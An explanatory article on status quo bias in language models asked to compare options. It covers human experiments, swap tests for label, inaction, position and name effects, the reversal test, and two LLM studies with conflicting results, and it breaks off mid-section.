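# Status quo favoritism in language models that compare options

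## What does it mean for a language model to favor the status quo?

Status quo favoritism is a tendency to choose the option already in place more often than the facts about the options justify. Economists and psychologists were measuring it in people by the 1980s. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may have the same tendency. This matters because people now ask them to compare products, job candidates, grant proposals and suppliers, and often act on the answer.

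Suppose a city's contract for school meals is about to run out. An official pastes two bids into a chat window, one from the current supplier and one from a company that has never worked for the city, and asks which to accept. The model recommends the current supplier. That bid may be better, but the prompt, meaning the text the official sent, also gave the current supplier four advantages unrelated to meals. The official called the company "our current supplier". The official also mentioned that the contract renews automatically unless the council votes otherwise, so keeping the supplier takes no action. The supplier's bid was listed first. Finally, the supplier is a national firm whose name appears often online, and therefore in the model's training text, while the other bidder's name hardly appears there.

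Any of the four could have tipped the recommendation, and the official cannot tell which from the answer. The difference matters because reordering the bids would not correct for the effect of a famous name. A recommendation to renew is also not evidence of bias in itself, since switching suppliers has real costs. Below, "incumbent" means the current supplier and "challenger" means the company that would replace it.

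### How a model arrives at a choice

Developers train a language model on a very large amount of text to predict the next piece of text, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. This later stage, called post-training, includes training on people's ratings of answers. The pieces of text are tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a prompt, the model computes a number for every token it could produce next, called a logit, and turns these numbers into probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the standard formula:

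probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ (the sum of e^(z/T) over all tokens)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The recommendation consists of tokens picked this way. Sometimes it follows a long stretch of written reasoning, which is then part of the text the model continues.

The model normally picks its answer by a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. Suppose it is choosing between "A" and "B", and the logit for "A" is higher by 0.6. At a temperature of 1 the model answers "A" about 65% of the time, and at 0.5 about 77%. At zero it should always answer "A". At a temperature above zero, the official who asks twice may get two different recommendations even if the model is working correctly.

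A model's answers can vary even at temperature zero, because providers process many users' requests together and the other requests in the batch can slightly change the arithmetic. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that this alone can change the completion a prompt gets, and that providers sometimes put an updated model behind an old name. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation from hardware and batching and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Answers therefore vary most when the options are closely matched. A small irrelevant advantage can also decide these close comparisons, so a serious test has to ask the same question many times or ask many similar questions.

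### The human experiments

The term "status quo bias" comes from *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, by the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988). They gave a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. Each decision had a neutral version, which presented all the options as new, and status quo versions, which described one option as the present arrangement and the others as departures from it. No student saw the same decision twice, and each option was described as the present arrangement for some students.

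One decision concerned a highway safety commission that had to divide its research budget between safer cars and safer roads, with four possible splits. In the neutral version, 5 of 28 students (18%) chose to give 70% to cars and 30% to roads. When the text said that the commission currently divided its money that way, 25 of 48 (52%) chose that split. When the text gave a different split as the current one, 13 of 80 (16%) chose it. These groups are small, and this decision produced some of the largest differences in the study. Still, across all the questions and group sizes, students chose 46 of the 66 options most often when the option was the status quo, less often in the neutral version, and least often when another option was the status quo.

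Samuelson and Zeckhauser then fitted a line through the pooled results:

share as status quo = 0.177 + 0.830 × neutral share

If an option's neutral share, meaning the share of people who would choose it when no option is the status quo, is 50% in a two-way choice, making it the status quo raises that share to 59%. With four equally attractive options, the status quo gets 38.5% and each rival gets 20.5%. The bias grows with the number of options in the sense that the status quo's relative gain is about 18% with two options and 54% with four. The bias shrinks as preferences get stronger. An option with a neutral share of 10% gains about 16 percentage points from being the status quo, and one with 90% gains little more than 2. Both findings follow from a single fitted line, which was the same for two, three and four options. Adding options matters because it leaves each of them with a smaller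 neutral share.

The design always listed the status quo option first, a weakness that matters more with models than with students. Samuelson and Zeckhauser saw the problem and found no order effects where they had varied the order, but they had not varied the position of the status quo option itself. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the decisions with two samples of just over 300 people each and put the options in random order. The bias was again strong in the budget task, present in choices of investments and jobs, and weak or absent in choices of car color.

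In real decisions, these advantages are even harder to separate. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied health insurance at Harvard University, where employees could change plans every year. Among employees aged 32 to 41, 33% of those who had enrolled before 1980 had the long-established Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, compared with 12% of recent enrollees. For the earlier enrollees, this was the current plan, the familiar one and presumably the one they kept if they did nothing, so we can't tell from the figures how much each advantage contributed.

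### Four tendencies and the swap test

The separation is easier with a language model because a tester can rewrite the prompt and give it to the same model again. The basic tool is the swap test, which asks the same question twice with one irrelevant feature exchanged between the options. If the recommendation moves with the feature instead of staying with the same bid, the feature influenced it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) used a closely related design to generate 30,000 tests, each a pair of prompts with at least one deliberate difference.

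A language model shows status quo bias, in the strict sense, when it prefers an option because the prompt describes it as the current one, and nothing else about the option differs. To test for this in a prompt that compares bids from two caterers, a researcher can move the words "our current supplier" from one caterer to the other without changing either bid.

Omission bias means preferring not to act, whatever the outcome. Action bias is the reverse, a preference for acting or making a change, whatever the outcome. Here the swap changes what happens if the council does nothing. In one prompt the old contract renews automatically, and in the other the work passes to the challenger unless the council votes to keep the incumbent.

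Status quo bias, a preference for the existing state, is easy to confuse with omission bias, a preference for inaction, because the existing state usually continues unless someone acts. *Status-quo and omission biases* (Ritov and Baron, 1992) separated the two with stories in which change came about unless somebody acted. People preferred inaction even when it meant change. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) did find some attachment to the status quo that was independent of omission bias, and it cites work by Maurice Schweitzer in which each bias appeared without the other. Some tests for models do not separate them. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark of such biases, cites this human research but puts both under one heading, so a high score there could come from either bias.

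Position bias means that a model's choice depends on where an option appears in the prompt. It can favor the first, last or a middle position, so it helps the incumbent only if the incumbent is in that position. The swap reverses the order. A model may also favor the answer "A" wherever it appears in the list. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in models, cites evidence that the letter often has a stronger effect than the position. A tester who moves the bids and their letters together cannot separate the two effects.

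Familiarity bias means ranking an option higher because its name is familiar from training, when all stated facts are equal. The swap tests for this by putting the national firm's name on the challenger's bid and the challenger's name on the national firm's. It cannot detect popularity bias, a related tendency to suggest well-known options more often than lesser-known ones when the user asks for suggestions without listing any options.

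### The choice as a score

It helps to write the choice down as a sum. Give each option a score:

score = quality + label bonus + inaction bonus + position bonus + name bonus

Quality covers everything that ought to count, such as price, menu and delivery record. An option gets a bonus only if it has the feature that bonus is for, and a bonus can be negative. If d is the incumbent's score minus the challenger's, the chance that the language model picks the incumbent is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)). Economists call this a logit model. It has the same form as the rule for picking between two tokens, but the score describes the language model's behavior, not a number stored inside it.

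Suppose the incumbent's bid has a quality of 5.0 and the challenger's 5.4. The label is worth 0.3, inaction 0.2, first position 0.4 and the familiar name 0.1, and in the official's prompt the incumbent has all four. The invented numbers work out like this:

| Feature exchanged | Incumbent's score | Challenger's score | Difference (d) | Chance of picking the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 65% |
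| Label | 5.7 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 50% |
| Inaction | 5.8 | 5.6 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Position | 5.6 | 5.8 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Name | 5.9 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| All four | 5.0 | 6.4 | −1.4 | 20% |

An exchange moves the bonus from one option to the other, so the difference d changes by twice the bonus. Reversing the order changes d from 0.6 to −0.2, a change of 0.8, so the position bonus is half of that, or 0.4. A tester sees only how often the model picks each option, but can calculate d from the incumbent's share of the picks, p, as the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The average of d in the first and last rows is −0.4, which is the true difference in quality. On quality alone, the model would pick the incumbent only 40% of the time.

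Counting changed recommendations is a much less sensitive measure. At temperature zero, this model would recommend the incumbent in the original prompt and would still recommend it after swapping the options' names or the inaction feature. The count would therefore miss both bonuses, which exist but are too small to reverse this decision.

Researchers already use scores of this kind. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes how models shop by adding up terms for position, tags, price and customer rating. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) gave five models a choice between software tools that differed in one part of their descriptions, and jointly estimated the effects of that part and of position. When only the tools' names differed, the models often chose the first tool listed. When a request needed a feature that only one tool had,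 all five models chose that tool even when it was listed second. A large enough difference in quality outweighs the bonuses, much as strong preferences did with the students.

A very large bonus causes the opposite problem. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between hotels and showed every pair in both orders. Five of the models, all small, chose the hotel shown first 88% to 100% of the time, so it's impossible to tell from their answers how much they value a brand or a low price. Li and colleagues had the same problem with Qwen3.7-Plus in some of their comparisons.

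The sum also assumes that the bonuses do not affect one another, which may be false. The word "current" might count for more in the first bid than in the second. A tester can check this by swapping two features at once and seeing whether the difference moves by the total of the two separate changes. A constant bonus also fits people's choices only roughly. A bonus large enough to give the status quo the 59% that Samuelson and Zeckhauser report for two options would give it about 33% among four equal options, but their fitted line gives 38.5%.

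The four bonuses in the sum can differ in size and even in sign, and the evidence so far suggests that they often do. Malberg and colleagues found that their 20 models, all from 2024 or earlier, leaned on average toward change in the status quo test. Of the 23 models in Kireyev's study that did not just follow the order of the options, 11 preferred all five big hotel chains to an independent hotel of the same price and measured quality, although the number fell to 7 once Kireyev took the neighborhood into account. The bonus for a familiar name can also go to the challenger, as when a national chain bids against the small local caterer that cooks the city's school meals.

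## When is it reasonable to prefer the existing option?

Renewing the school meals contract may be the right decision, so anyone who calls that recommendation biased needs a standard for what a careful adviser would have said given the same information. Philosophers disagree on what "status quo bias" means. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines it as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) leaves irrationality out of the definition and argues that the preference is sometimes fully rational.

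Nebel detects the preference by asking whether it would persist if the person learned that the option was not the status quo. For a language model, we can test this by swapping which option is presented as the incumbent. A recommendation that changes with the swap may still be sound, because incumbency can bring real advantages. If a city already uses a caterer, keeping that caterer saves the cost of switching, and the same would be true of the other firm if it were the incumbent. A preference for the incumbent is unjustified when incumbency changed the recommendation and neither the prompt nor a sensible inference from it accounts for a change of that size.

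### Good reasons to stay

The most obvious good reason to keep the existing option is the cost of switching. Samuelson and Zeckhauser give the example of a company that owns a computer system and keeps buying compatible equipment because replacing everything would cost too much. Suppose the city would pay $30,000 once to change caterers and would then save $12,000 a year. It should switch if the contract lasts five years, since it would save $60,000, but not if the contract lasts two years, since it would save only $24,000. The prompt therefore has to give both the switching cost and the length of the contract. If the model has this information and still recommends the incumbent until the total savings reach $80,000, the switching cost explains $30,000 of that threshold but not the other $50,000.

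Money already spent is a bad reason to prefer the existing option, though it resembles this one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser recall that Lockheed kept building an unprofitable airliner, the L-1011, hoping to recover its investment. Its shares rose 18% the day after it announced the cancellation. If the city paid for the incumbent's kitchen last year, it can't get that money back, whoever wins the contract. The kitchen matters only if the challenger couldn't use it and the city would have to pay for another.

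Other people may also have made plans that depend on the incumbent. Workers learn skills that are useful to only one employer, and long-term buyers and sellers build relationships that they would have to rebuild with someone else. In the city's case, a local farm may have planted crops for the caterer's menu. A prompt supports this reason much better if it names the people who rely on the arrangement and what they would lose than if it only mentions "a long and valued partnership."

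Waiting can be worth more than switching when a change cannot be undone and better information is coming. Suppose a city is considering a new option that is equally likely to be $10,000 a year better or $8,000 a year worse than its current one, and a trial in a neighboring city will show which within a year. Switching permanently now has an expected gain of $1,000 a year, or $5,000 over five years. Waiting for the trial and switching only if it goes well gives the city a 50% chance of gaining $40,000 over the remaining four years, for an expected gain of $20,000. If the city could switch back at no cost, switching now would be worth $21,000, because the city would also get the first year's expected gain. Whether to wait therefore depends on the exit terms and on when better information will arrive.

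Because comparing options takes effort, someone who did it carefully once may reasonably keep their choice until circumstances change. Samuelson and Zeckhauser add that people who have forgotten their reasons may still presume that they had good ones. They acknowledge that this makes their own experiment harder to interpret. The students who divided the highway safety budget knew almost nothing about the merits of the options, so they could plausibly infer that somebody had picked the current split for a reason.

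A language model could draw the same inference from the words "our current supplier". The inference is weak if the prompt describes both bids in detail, and it has no basis if the prompt states that the city chose the incumbent by lot. An experimenter can also rule out other good reasons to prefer the existing option, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser did in their investment question by telling students that the taxes and commissions on any change were insignificant. A remaining preference for the incumbent looks more like bias as the prompt rules out more of these reasons.

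### How much is a track record worth?

A long record deserves weight because a good average from a few customers may be luck. One common way to allow for this is to start every supplier at the average for its trade and let its own reviews pull the estimate away. Suppose the average caterer has a rating of 3.8, and count that as 20 reviews. For a caterer with n reviews that average r:

estimate = (20 × 3.8 + n × r) ÷ (20 + n)

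| Caterer | Average rating | Reviews | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 4.4 | 2,000 | 4.39 |
| Newcomer | 4.5 | 10 | 4.03 |
| Newcomer, later | 4.5 | 2,000 | 4.49 |

A model should recommend the incumbent when the newcomer has only 10 reviews, even though the newcomer's average is higher. If the newcomer keeps its average of 4.5, it overtakes the incumbent at its 113th review. At 2,000 reviews the model should recommend the newcomer unless there is some other reason to prefer the incumbent.

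The figure of 20 is a judgment about how much caterers really differ and how much individual reviews vary. The exact figure hardly matters here, because the incumbent ranks above the newcomer, which has 10 reviews, at any weight of 2 or more. A model can make this comparison only if the prompt includes the number of reviews. Given only the two averages, it can at most guess that the established firm has more reviews.

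### Is a known name evidence of quality?

Favoring a well-known name can be reasonable, and the same formula shows when. Suppose caterers with nationally known names average 4.3 instead of 3.8. If the firm with 10 reviews has such a name, its estimate rises from 4.03 to 4.37. With 2,000 reviews, the name raises the estimate by only 0.005. A name is useful when other information is missing, and a model that gives it much weight alongside a full record is counting the same evidence twice. The 4.3 average also has to hold for the service being compared, since a firm can become famous through advertising.

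Customers can reasonably stay with a brand without knowing whether it is better than its rivals. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a model by the economist Richard Schmalensee in which a buyer cannot tell two brands apart, picks one and stays with it if it proves reliable. When failures are rare, most buyers stay with whichever brand they tried first. Their loyalty is evidence that the brand works, but not that it is better than the one they never tried.

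In 1980 the brewer Schlitz took advantage of this on live television. It served its own beer and Budweiser in unmarked containers to 100 confirmed Budweiser drinkers, and between 45% and 55% preferred Schlitz. The test was an advertising stunt, but its result fits Schmalensee's account. Experiments with real and invented brands could measure how much weight models give to names.

When two options have equal expected quality, a single user loses nothing on average if the model picks the better-known one. If the model also picks the better-known option whenever the newcomer's estimated lead is under 0.05 rating points, the user loses less than 0.05 points of expected quality on any one purchase. A user who buys often may lose more, because trying the newcomer would have shown whether it was worth buying again. The effect on a whole market can also be larger, since newcomers that nobody tries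 never get the reviews that would make them better known.

### The reversal test

Ratings and prices don't help with many decisions because nobody has measured the consequences. Bostrom and Ord designed their test for these cases. Their main example is a safe and affordable technology that would raise human intelligence. Critics expected it to do more harm than good, for example by increasing boredom or inequality, or by leading to better weapons.

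The first step of the test is to ask these critics whether lowering everyone's intelligence would be good. Presumably nearly all would say no, which commits them to the view that present human intelligence is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction makes things worse. That could be true, but a quantity that can take a wide range of values usually has few such points, and it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the critics need to explain why it is, and that if they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

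The reversal test does not count against people who oppose a change because they want the opposite change. Bostrom and Ord note that the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement, seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now. His position may pass the test because it does not defend the present level of influence. The US President's Council on Bioethics had more to explain, because it raised worries about much longer lives but also said that it would not want shorter ones and that the present average was not ideal.

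One explanation critics can offer is that natural selection would have found a different value if it had been better. Bostrom and Ord accept this argument for the ratio of heart size to body size, but reply that the conditions affecting intelligence have changed. A large brain was harder to sustain when food was scarce, and a baby's large head was more dangerous before cesarean sections. Evolution may also never have produced the better design, and it selects for reproduction, which doesn't necessarily make for a good life. The same doubts apply to a contract whose terms have "evolved" over many years, since they may suit conditions that no longer exist or serve the negotiators better than the pupils.

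Transition costs can justify keeping the existing option even when a better one exists. For example, the United States might be right to keep its customary units although the metric system is better. Bostrom and Ord reply that the transition costs of enhancement would come only once while the benefits would last, and that schools rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons anyway. They concede that nobody can add up all these costs exactly, so weighing them against the benefits depends on intuitions that may be biased.

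Risk is another possible reason to keep the existing option. A change might turn out far worse than expected, but it might also turn out far better. Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty favors staying only if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains, with each weighted by its probability. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen science, literature or most of the other benefits. This is a strong reply to a general fear of the unknown, but there is still a case for waiting when the change is permanent and better information is coming.

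### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord added a longer version, mainly to deal with transition costs. Suppose a poison that will cause mild brain damage enters the water supply, and nobody can remove it. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and most people would approve of it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent than before unless somebody intervenes. Should the authorities add new poison to keep intelligence where it is?

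Almost everyone would refuse to add the new poison. Leaving the water clean leads to the same result as enhancing people who were never poisoned, so someone who approves of the therapy and rejects the new poison has a strong reason to favor enhancement today. The schools and tax codes would have to adapt in either case, so anyone who rejects the poison has already weighed that disruption, along with the risks of a more intelligent population.

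The thought experiment separates two meanings of "status quo", which can refer to the present state or to the result of doing nothing. When the poison arrives, preserving the present level of intelligence requires action. When it leaves, doing nothing lets the level rise. Status quo bias and omission bias differ in the same way. A person whose judgments follow one meaning at the first stage and the other at the second has to decide what is good about the outcome itself.

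The double test can support keeping the existing option. Bostrom and Ord consider making everyone four inches taller, which would bring no obvious benefit and require new clothes, vehicles and buildings. If some natural factor threatened to make people shorter, it might be reasonable to give them growth hormone, and to stop once the factor had gone. The preference for people's present height would then hold at both stages of the test.

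### Cohen's defense of existing value

One argument for preferring the existing option is that valuable things deserve some loyalty simply because they already exist. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias toward keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. A person may value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of their special relation to it.

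*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) uses Michelangelo's *David* as an example. Suppose Michelangelo could have made an even more beautiful *Eve*, but only by destroying *David* and reusing its rare material. On Cohen's view, we should keep *David*, because replacing it with a better statue treats it as valuable only for the beauty it contains. A wedding dress has the personal kind of value, since a finer dress would be no substitute in the eyes of the bride who wore it.

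If Cohen is right, a critic of enhancement can answer the reversal test by saying that both raising and lowering intelligence would damage valuable ways of life that exist now. Cohen denied that the test applied to his view, because Bostrom and Ord assess only the value of consequences. Nebel replies that the test does apply, since an outcome can be better partly because people preserved what they had reason to preserve. He argues that Cohen's principle therefore helps a preference for the status quo pass the test, but calls this only a partial rescue because the benefits of change may still be greater. Cohen allowed that a sufficiently better replacement could justify the loss of something valuable, and held that justice always takes priority over conservation.

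Critics of Cohen doubt that existence alone explains why we should keep a valuable thing rather than replace it with a better one. Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo has just finished *Eve* and immediately wants to destroy it to make something even better. That seems much less objectionable than destroying *David*, which suggests that a long shared history matters more than mere existence. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, likewise argues that historical significance can explain many of Cohen's cases. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the reason to keep things on people's attachment to them and the pain of losing them.

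These accounts agree closely enough to guide an adviser. A city considering demolishing its old market hall has something to conserve, and a good prompt would describe the hall's history and the people who care about it. A catering contract is normally valuable only for the meals it provides. When Coca-Cola replaced its original recipe in 1985, its drinkers protested. Nebel similarly says that the recipe is probably not valuable for its own sake, though some people might see it as part of their culture.

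### Testing an adviser

The reversal test is easy to adapt to a language model. Suppose the city pays $4.00 per meal. A tester asks whether it should pay $4.40 and, in a separate conversation, whether it should pay $3.60. If the model advises against both, it implies that $4.00 is better than either. There may be a good reason, such as a nutrition standard that costs exactly that much to meet. The tester can then present $4.40 as the current price, change nothing else, and ask about a cut to $4.00. If the model advises against the cut, it has ranked the same two prices in opposite orders, which is consistent only if changing the price is itself a drawback.

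In the double version, food prices rise by 10%, so the city has to pay $4.40 instead of $4.00 to keep the meals as they were. Food prices later fall back, and $4.40 then buys better meals. If the model recommended the increase and now recommends against returning to $4.00, it is recommending the same better meals at $4.40 that it recommended against before food prices rose.

The test can also find signs of a preference for change. If a model recommends both $4.40 and $3.60 over $4.00, its answers imply that the current price is worse than both a higher and a lower one. That would be as much of a coincidence as the current price being a local optimum.

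The reversal test doesn't directly help with a choice between two caterers, because it needs a quantity that can go up or down. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that even Bostrom and Ord overestimate the range of cases in which the test is useful. The test is also weaker for large changes, because a wide interval is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one.

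Nebel treats a failed test as fallible evidence of irrational bias, and language models call for more caution. A person who can't explain a preference may admit it, but a model can usually write a plausible explanation on request, whether or not it affected the answer. A tester therefore has to check the explanation against the facts in the prompt, then change those facts to see whether the recommendation changes accordingly.

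## Do models choose an option because it is described as the current one?

Two large experiments varied which option was described as the current one, with opposite results. In one, all five models favored the option that the prompt presented as the status quo. In the other, 18 of 20 models were less inclined to choose it. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, favored the status quo in the first experiment and the alternative in the second, so the choice of models probably doesn't fully explain the difference, although the two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4o.

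### The highway budget

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, gave models the highway safety question that Samuelson and Zeckhauser had put to students. They wanted to know whether economists can try out an experiment on simulated people before paying real participants, so they told the models to simulate 24 different people. Each held one of twelve opinions about the importance of car and highway safety, and either owned a car or didn't.

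Each of these chose among four budgets, which gave cars 70%, 60%, 50% or 30% of the money and highways the rest. The question came in four versions, each describing a different budget as the current one. Students who saw all four would probably notice the change, but a model has no memory of earlier conversations unless the prompt includes them, so the same simulated person could answer every version. The five models answered at a temperature of 1, and the analysis covers 6,999 choices.

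Horton and colleagues analyzed the choices with a conditional logit model, which extends the scoring rule for two caterers to any number of options:

chance of choosing option i = e^(sᵢ) ÷ (the sum of e^s over all four options)

sᵢ = a × (percentage for cars in option i) + b × (1 if option i is the status quo, otherwise 0)

The number b is the label bonus. For each value of b, the last column below gives the share of choices the status quo would get among four otherwise equally attractive options. Without a bonus, it would get 25%.

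| Model | Label bonus (b) | Share for the status quo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.931 | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.911 | 45% |
| DeepSeek | 0.762 | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.703 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.316 | 31% |

For people, Samuelson and Zeckhauser's fitted line gives 38.5%, which corresponds to a bonus of about 0.63. GPT-4o had half that bonus, and the other four models had more. However, the line averages over all their questions. On the budget question, the students chose the split with 70% for cars more often when it was the status quo, and the size of that shift corresponds to a bonus of about 1.6. The models may well have been less biased than the students on that question.

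Horton and colleagues write in their introduction that some models "barely" show the bias, but in their results that all of them show it to a considerable degree. The coefficients support the claim that all the models show the bias. Even GPT-4o's bonus is more than five times its standard error of 0.058, so chance is a very poor explanation. But "considerable" is too strong a word for GPT-4o, since its bonus moves the share only from 25% to 31%. The sentence in the introduction may be left over from an early draft, which tested versions of GPT-3, but this is a guess.

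GPT-4o's rank also depends on the measure. Another version of the analysis replaces the label bonus with a penalty for each percentage point of difference between an option's share for cars and the present share. The penalty was 0.040 per point for GPT-4, 0.023 for GPT-4o and 0.020 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so GPT-4o was no longer the least biased. It seems to have favored options close to the present budget without always choosing that exact budget. Some of the apparent preference for the status quo could therefore be avoidance of large changes, although the version with the label bonus fits the choices slightly better.

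### A thousand management decisions

The experiment by Malberg and colleagues found the opposite. Its 30,000 tests include 1,000 for status quo bias. The researchers had GPT-4o write 200 scenarios, one for each of eight kinds of manager in 25 groups of industries, and then reviewed them by hand. In one scenario, a clinical operations manager at a drug company must decide whether to go ahead with the last large trial of a drug after seeing earlier results. GPT-4o also filled in the details of five tests per scenario for each bias. The researchers read a random sample of 300 tests, ten for each bias, and found three with flaws that could matter.

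Each status quo test presents one option as the status quo and the other as the alternative, and then exchanges these descriptions in a second prompt. The model can reason in writing before it selects an answer on a seven-point scale. In a random half of the tests, the researchers reversed the order of the answers. They ran every model at temperature zero and scored each pair of answers, in most of their tests, with this formula:

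score = k × (a₁ − a₂) ÷ (the larger of a₁ and a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the answers to the two prompts, and k is 1 or −1, depending on the order of the options. A positive score means a preference for the status quo, and a negative score means a preference for change.

On a scale from 1 (strong preference for caterer A) to 7 (strong preference for caterer B), a model might answer 5 when A is the current supplier and 2 when B is. It leans toward the caterer that doesn't have the contract both times, and its score is −3 ÷ 5, or −0.6. A model that answers 2 both times scores zero, because it prefers A equally whichever caterer has the contract.

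The formula shows the direction of a bias better than its size. A move from 1 to 2 on the scale scores 0.5, while a move from 6 to 7 scores only 0.14. A score of −0.4 therefore doesn't mean that the bias affected 40% of decisions, and it can't be compared directly with a label bonus in the budget experiment.

Malberg and colleagues report an average status quo bias score of −0.42, where a negative score means a preference for change. This average includes a control that chose answers at random and scored −0.03, and without it the average for the 20 models is about −0.44. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the most negative score (−0.69). Claude 3 Haiku scored −0.61, Gemini 1.5 Pro −0.59, the largest Llama model −0.55, GPT-4o −0.43 and GPT-4o mini −0.31. The only models with positive scores were two small ones, Phi-3.5 (0.05) and the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 (0.24).

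The disposition effect was the only other one of the 30 biases with a clearly negative average. People tend to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it, but the models preferred to sell the losing investment. Malberg and colleagues interpret both results as a preference for change, but this preference did not appear for every bias related to status quo bias. The average was −0.05 for the endowment effect, which means asking more for something one owns than one would pay to get it. The models did show loss aversion, a common explanation of status quo bias in people, with an average of 0.33.

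### Why do the results differ?

The experiments differ in many ways at once:

| | Highway budget | Management decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Material | A well-known question from 1988 | New tests, written mostly by GPT-4o |
| Role given to the model | A person with an opinion on road safety | A manager |
| Options | Four ways to divide a budget | Two courses of action |
| Description of the status quo | "Maintain present budget amounts" | One option presented as the status quo, the other as the alternative |
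| Answer | One of the budgets | A point on a seven-point scale |
| Temperature | 1 | 0 |

Neither team changed these features one at a time, so any account of the disagreement is partly conjecture, but some explanations are unlikely. The scoring formula did not create the preference for change, since the random control scored close to zero. Position bias is also a poor explanation, because half the tests reversed the order of the answers. GPT-4o wrote the tests it later took, which could have affected its score, but 17 other models also favored change. The number of options and the temperature could make a bias look larger or smaller, but it's hard to see how either would reverse it.

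Memorization is a more serious possibility. Economists have discussed the highway question for decades, and a model may have learned from their papers that people answering it favor the status quo. It might then repeat that answer here but show no such preference on other questions. Horton and colleagues tested for this risk in a different experiment, where models judged whether a shop may raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They translated the question into ten languages, replaced the shovels with other goods and situations, and had GPT-4 write versions meant to produce different answers. The main result mostly held: simulated conservatives found price rises fairer than simulated socialists did. These checks support the shovel result, but they don't show whether the status quo result would hold for a new budget question.

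Another of their experiments suggests that models may not reproduce the results of a famous study even when they were trained on it. In games where one player decides how to divide money, models without an assigned personality chose quite differently from the original human subjects, although the published study was almost certainly in the models' training data. This weakens the memorization explanation for the budget result but does not refute it.

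The description of changes as cuts is an equally plausible cause. When cars currently received 60% of the budget, the prompt described the 70% option as a decrease in the highway program and an equal increase for cars. Every option except "maintain" took money from one of the two safety programs, so a model that avoids recommending such cuts would keep the present budget for that reason alone. In the management tests, changing course does not always mean cutting something. To test this explanation, an experimenter could describe every budget only by its final shares and label one of them "current".

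The manager's role could push in the other direction. Business writing often describes managers who see a problem and change something. A prompt that mentions an alternative may also suggest that somebody had a reason to propose it, just as calling an option current may suggest that somebody had a reason to choose it. This is conjecture, because the experiment did not compare managers with anyone else. The subject matter may contribute too, since a public safety budget invites more caution than many company decisions.

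An experiment on the school meals contract could separate three of these explanations. It would use new bids, so that no model could have memorized the result. Half the prompts would tell the model it is a manager, and half would give it no role. Half would call the incumbent's bid "current", and half would describe choosing the challenger as ending the incumbent's contract. If the model preferred the incumbent only when the prompt mentioned ending the contract, that wording would be the likely cause. If the preference appeared in no version, memorization would become a better explanation of the highway result.

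### A student who has worked with you before

The label in a status quo test can carry more information than it seems to. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) adapted the student admissions tests from Echterhoff and colleagues' *Cognitive Bias in High-Stakes Decision-Making with LLMs* (2024) to models with assigned personalities. In the adapted status quo test, the default option is a student who "previously worked with you".

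That phrase describes a relationship as well as a default. An admissions officer who has worked with a student knows whether the student is reliable, and may have agreed to work together because of earlier good results. Choosing that student can therefore be sensible, even if the evidence is weak. Admitting a student also doesn't continue an existing arrangement the way renewing a catering contract does. A preference for the student in this test could come from status quo bias, trust in a track record, or both.

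Moving the phrase from one student to another shows whether it affects the model's choice, but not why. An experimenter could add that the student's earlier work was brief and revealed nothing relevant to admission. If the model still preferred that student just as strongly, the track record would be a weaker explanation for the preference.

Thousands of similar admissions prompts can measure a model's behavior in admissions precisely and still be a poor guide to its behavior with contracts or budgets. Malberg and colleagues measured how repetitive the wording is in the two collections of tests. The admissions tests scored 0.96 and the management tests 0.72, where higher values mean more repetition.

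### Imitating people and advising them

Horton and colleagues want a model to make the mistakes that people make, whereas an official who asks a model about two catering bids wants it to avoid them. A tendency to favor the current option can be accurate in a simulation of people but harmful in advice, so it matters which task produced it.

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, directly studied whether GPT agents imitate human biases. They first had 1,100 people talk to a chatbot and then answer one of three questions adapted from Samuelson and Zeckhauser, each with two options. In the highway budget question, 14% chose to give cars 60% of the money when an equal split was the status quo. This rose to 23% when neither option was the status quo and 51% when the 60% option was. People also tended to stay in a college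 job. They showed no significant bias in the investment question, where about three quarters chose the less risky company in every version.

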